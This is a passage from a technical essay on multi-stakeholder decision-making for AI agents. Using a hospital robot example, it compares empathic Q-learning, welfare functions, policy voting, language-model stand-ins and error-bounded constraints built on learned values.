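The first agent loses 1 unit by returning the key and saves the second agent 90, so a coefficient just above 1/90 is enough. It loses 8 units by letting the second agent go first and saves that agent 8, so this requires a coefficient above 1 and leaves the total unchanged. A small coefficient achieves almost everything here, which is encouraging because nobody has to choose it precisely.

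However, the thresholds depend on the scale of the second agent's rewards. If all its rewards were ten times larger, it could behave exactly the same way, but the thresholds would fall to 1/900 and 0.1. An agent with a coefficient of 0.5 would then let the other go first.

Alamdari and colleagues assume that the distribution over value functions is already available, so the agent learns how to act on other people's interests without learning what those interests are. They suggest that designers could obtain the distribution by watching the environment, running simulations or crowdsourcing, and warn that a wrong distribution could make a harmful policy look beneficial.

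Another version needs less information about the affected parties. It rewards the agent for leaving others able to start various tasks, even if no one knows which task they will choose. For example, returning the key lets whoever comes next make boxes. This protects people's freedom of action but not their comfort, since waking A prevents very few tasks.

### Trading places

The place-swapping agent in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* learns ordinary action values $Q$ for itself and a second set that takes the other party into account. The training target for the second set is

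$$\beta\,\bigl[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\bigr]+(1-\beta)\,\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s'_{\text{swap}},a').$$

The state $s'_{\text{swap}}$ is the next state with the two parties' positions exchanged, and $\beta$ is the selfishness weight. As in the lane-merging planner, the formula accounts for the effect on the other party over only one step.

In the first experiment, a robot shares a room with a cat that wanders at random. When they collide, whichever is above or to the right harms the other, and a harmed cat disappears. The robot earns a reward of 1 for every step it keeps working, so a selfish robot has a reason to harm the cat, which is the only danger in the room. Less selfish robots harmed the cat less often, but they also learned more slowly and survived for less time.

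In the second experiment, a robot and a human can collect nine batteries. Each collector's first battery is worth 1.0, their second 0.9, and so on. If the robot takes eight and the human one, their total is $5.2+1.0=6.2$, whereas a split of five and four gives $4.0+3.4=7.4$. The two rewards were most equal at $\beta=0.5$. At 0.25, the robot took fewer batteries than the human.

The researchers themselves give an example in which the assumption of similar rewards fails. A robot may earn a reward for plugging itself into a wall, but a cat wouldn't. They suggest letting the other party signal when the agent's empathy has failed.

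### One objective for each stakeholder

A multi-objective MDP can keep people's interests apart. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, describe a scheme with one reward for each stakeholder and a welfare function that combines the totals. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) cites a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi in support of a weighted sum. Vamplew and colleagues discuss two alternatives:

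$$\text{Generalised Gini: }\sum_i w_i\,v_i^{\uparrow}\qquad\qquad\text{Nash: }\Bigl(\prod_{i=1}^{n}v_i\Bigr)^{1/n}$$

The arrow means that the function sorts the values from lowest to highest before weighting them. The weights decrease, so the worst-off person counts most.

In the hospital, suppose sleep is worth 4 to A and early medicine is worth 5 to B, and going without is worth 0 to either patient. If the robot uses the corridor with probability $x$, A expects $4(1-x)$ and B expects $5x$. With Gini weights of 1 and 0.5, the best choice is $x=4/9$, which gives each patient about 2.2. The Nash function is highest at $x=1/2$. If the designer halves B's values, the Gini solution rises to $x=0.62$ because B now looks worse off, while the Nash solution stays at $x=1/2$.

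Both calculations apply the welfare function to each patient's average. The designer could instead score every delivery separately and average the scores. One patient gets nothing on each delivery, so the Gini score is 2.5 for the corridor and 2 for the detour. The robot therefore always uses the corridor. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) recommends scoring averages when a policy runs many times and the rewards accumulate, and scoring outcomes when a single run matters most. On a ward, scoring averages evens out what the two patients receive only if the same two stay for many deliveries.

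Having many stakeholders is also a practical problem, since most multi-objective learning research, according to Vamplew and colleagues, uses only two to four objectives.

#### Voting on policies

*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) uses voting to avoid comparing the sizes of different people's gains and losses. Ranking every policy isn't feasible because the number of deterministic policies grows exponentially with the number of states, so the paper works with occupancy measures instead. The valid occupancy measures form a region, and a policy's rank for one person is the share of the region's volume made up of occupancy measures that person likes less. Multiplying someone's rewards by ten doesn't change these ranks.

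They adapt several voting rules to this setting, and their experiments favour one called quantile fairness, which looks for a policy that ranks reasonably high for everyone. In the hospital, a policy that uses the corridor with probability $x$ is better for B than a share $x$ of all policies, and better for A than a share $1-x$. The fairest choice is $x=1/2$, and it would still be 1/2 if B stood to gain 50, because ranks don't measure how much anyone gains.

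Volumes also depend on how the designer describes the options. If the model lists two identical detours, one past the lifts and one past the stairs, the region becomes a triangle, A's rank becomes $(1-x)^2$, and the two ranks are equal at $x\approx0.29$. The robot would then use the corridor much less often, although neither patient cares which detour it takes.

### Language models as stand-ins

Recent work uses language models so that people have to answer fewer questions. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) introduces EARS, which learns a reward function from comparisons between imagined courses of events. A language model can make these comparisons by following a stakeholder's written description of what they want. In three sequential decision-making domains, EARS produced rewards closer to the true ones than those a language model wrote directly. It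 also did at least as well as methods that compare real courses of events.

This would help in a hospital, because nobody would have to wake A to learn that A objects to being woken. But the tests used language models and known reward functions to make the comparisons, and the paper leaves open whether human stakeholders can judge imagined events that may be physically impossible.

*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) comes closer to planning for several people. Its planner writes a statement one word or word fragment at a time, with a separate reward for each participant. The reward is based on the probability that a language model, given the participant's written opinion, assigns to each continuation. The researchers compared such scores with ratings by 42 people, who had each written an opinion on abortion and rated five statements from 1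 to 5.

Five ratings are too few to validate one person's stand-in. If there are no ties, random scores have a rank correlation of at least 0.5 with that person's ratings about 22% of the time. The test can show that the method works across the group, but a participant whose stand-in is wrong might never find out. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) also studies models that take individuals' places in group decisions, where the same problem could arise.

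### What behaviour leaves open

The most basic objection to learned preferences is that different preferences can produce the same behaviour. For Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, the problem is that people's choices don't reveal the scale of their values.

As a check in the Pac-Man experiment, Noothigattu and colleagues tried to recover the game's ordinary rewards from a player that maximised them. The recovered rewards differed from the true ones by more than scale. Eating a ghost is worth less than half as much as winning in the true rewards, but twice as much in the recovered ones. Both sets of rewards lead to nearly the same play, so the recovered rewards are good enough for imitating the player. But a planner that used them to weigh the player's wish to eat a ghost against someone else's interests would badly misjudge the strength of that wish.

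Behaviour also depends on what people expect. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that an action can have different values under different assumptions about planning or a partner, even when preferences stay the same. If A doesn't ring the bell after the robot passes, A may not mind the noise, or may have learned that nobody comes when it rings.

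*Masked IRL* (2025) learns from demonstrations paired with descriptions in words, so that a robot can work out which feature of the demonstration mattered. Like many such methods, it assumes that people are "noisily rational", choosing a trajectory with probability proportional to $e^{R}$, where $R$ is the trajectory's reward.

This assumption treats everyone as equally prone to mistakes, so it only appears to solve the problem of scale. Suppose A and B each choose between a quiet room and a noisy one. If A picks the quiet room 88% of the time, the formula makes it worth 2 units more to A than the noisy one. B wants quiet just as much but is more seriously ill, and is confused by medication. If B therefore picks the quiet room only 73% of the time, the formula makes it worth just 1 unit more to B, and B's preference counts for half as much as A's.

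### Exaggeration and resignation

People who know that their answers affect the robot's route have a reason to exaggerate. Under act utilitarianism, A can keep the robot out of the corridor by reporting a loss of 6 instead of 4, and B can respond by reporting a gain of 7. The Golden Rule is even easier to exploit, because any one patient on a ward of fifty can block a route by reporting a loss above the tolerance.

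Asking people to rank outcomes instead of scoring them removes the benefit of inflating the numbers. With only two routes, a patient can do no better than name the one they prefer. But Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that with three or more possible outcomes, every deterministic voting rule except dictatorship sometimes rewards a dishonest ballot.

Another reply is to observe people's reactions instead of asking them. In *Adaptive Alignment*, Harland, Vamplew and colleagues (2024) propose an agent that learns many policies in advance, each suited to a different balance of objectives. After acting, it interprets the user's facial expression or non-verbal sounds and switches to a policy that fits better. They expect this to reduce the bias in people's answers, but they also note that users may change their behaviour as they come to understand the system. For example, a patient could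 learn to groan loudly to make the robot turn around.

Harland and colleagues' proposal lets a robot follow changing preferences, but the robot can correct bad behaviour only after someone has reacted to it. They therefore recommend explanations and repair as well as a new policy. The robot also watches its user, who might be the nurse who sent it rather than the patients it passes.

Preferences that adapt to bad conditions are harder to handle, because learning from reactions can make the conditions worse. If A has given up complaining, the robot counts each silent night as evidence that A doesn't mind and uses the corridor more often, which gives A more reason to give up. Two of the methods above avoid this loop. An agent that keeps tasks available to A does so whether or not A still tries to do them, and an empathic agent relies on its own values, which A's resignation doesn't lower. A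 hospital could also set a minimum amount of undisturbed sleep.

### The price of being known

A robot that learns from faces and voices needs a camera and a microphone beside patients' beds. The value function it learns may also reveal pain, fear or confusion that a patient would rather hide. Patients can't easily avoid this, since they can't leave the ward whenever the robot passes.

Refusing to provide data can also put people at a disadvantage. *NAEL* (Lerma and Peñaloza, 2025) describes an agent that divides scarce water between two communities and a wildlife sanctuary. It chooses the allocation with the lowest total expected "free energy", a measure of uncertainty and surprise, across all the parties and the environment. In the paper's illustration, the agent may give a community lower priority if the data about it are uncertain, so a community that kept its records private could receive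 less water. It would be safer to give people full protection until they volunteer information that justifies less.

The choice of principle also affects how much people have to reveal. The Golden Rule uses A's values only to decide which actions to forbid, so a "do not disturb" sign on the door could replace A's whole value function, but act utilitarianism allows no such simple substitute.

### A learned value inside a hard constraint

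The fixed values $V_i$ in the Golden Rule and act utilitarianism can be learned from data instead of set by a designer. The constraint stays linear, so the planner's computation is no harder. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) similarly separates estimating each party's rewards from choosing how to combine them. The solver will still satisfy the constraint exactly, as Svegliato and colleagues intended, but the constraint will use an estimate $\hat V_i$.

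A guarantee about the person's true values requires a limit on the error. Suppose that the estimate is never wrong by more than $\varepsilon$ in any state, and that the planner correctly predicts how its actions affect people. A loss is the difference between two averages of these values, so the estimated loss can be wrong by at most $2\varepsilon$:

$$\text{true loss}\le\text{estimated loss}+2\varepsilon$$

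A planner that uses a tolerance of $\tau-2\varepsilon$ therefore keeps every true loss within $\tau$. With $\tau=2$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$, an estimated loss of 1.8 could be a true loss of 2.8, so the planner has to reject any action with an estimated loss above 1, including some acceptable ones. If $\varepsilon$ is greater than 1, the reduced tolerance is negative, and even leaving a patient undisturbed fails the test. The system may then be unrealizable, which is a sign that the estimates aren't good enough for this limit.

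Act utilitarianism is more sensitive to errors because it adds them up. With $N$ members, the chosen action's true total can fall short of the best by $\tau+2N\varepsilon$. For the two patients and $\varepsilon=0.5$, the errors could contribute 2 units, more than the 1-unit difference between the corridor and the detour. If the tolerance is already zero, the developer can't reduce it to compensate.

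Finding a reliable $\varepsilon$ is the hard part. Learning algorithms usually aim for a low average error, but the Golden Rule needs a limit on the error in every state. The planner also tends to choose actions whose harm has been underestimated. Suppose a ward has ten shortcuts that would each harm some patient by 3 units, and each independently has a 5% chance that its harm is estimated at below 2. The chance that at least one passes the test at a tolerance of 2 is about 40%, and the planner will use it if it saves time.

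If the error limit holds only with some probability, so does the guarantee. With 99% confidence in the limit for each of 20 patients, the confidence that all 20 limits hold could be as low as 80%. An error of "0.5 units" also has no clear meaning until the unit is tied to something outside the data, such as an hour of sleep.

A developer can avoid relying on a single estimate by keeping several candidate value functions for each person and forbidding any action that fails under any of them. This only removes more actions, so the constraint stays linear, and the protection is exact if the true value function is among the candidates. But if the robot keeps learning after deployment, someone has to solve the problem again whenever the candidates change, and a new candidate could make the system unrealizable while the robot is already delivering B's medicine.
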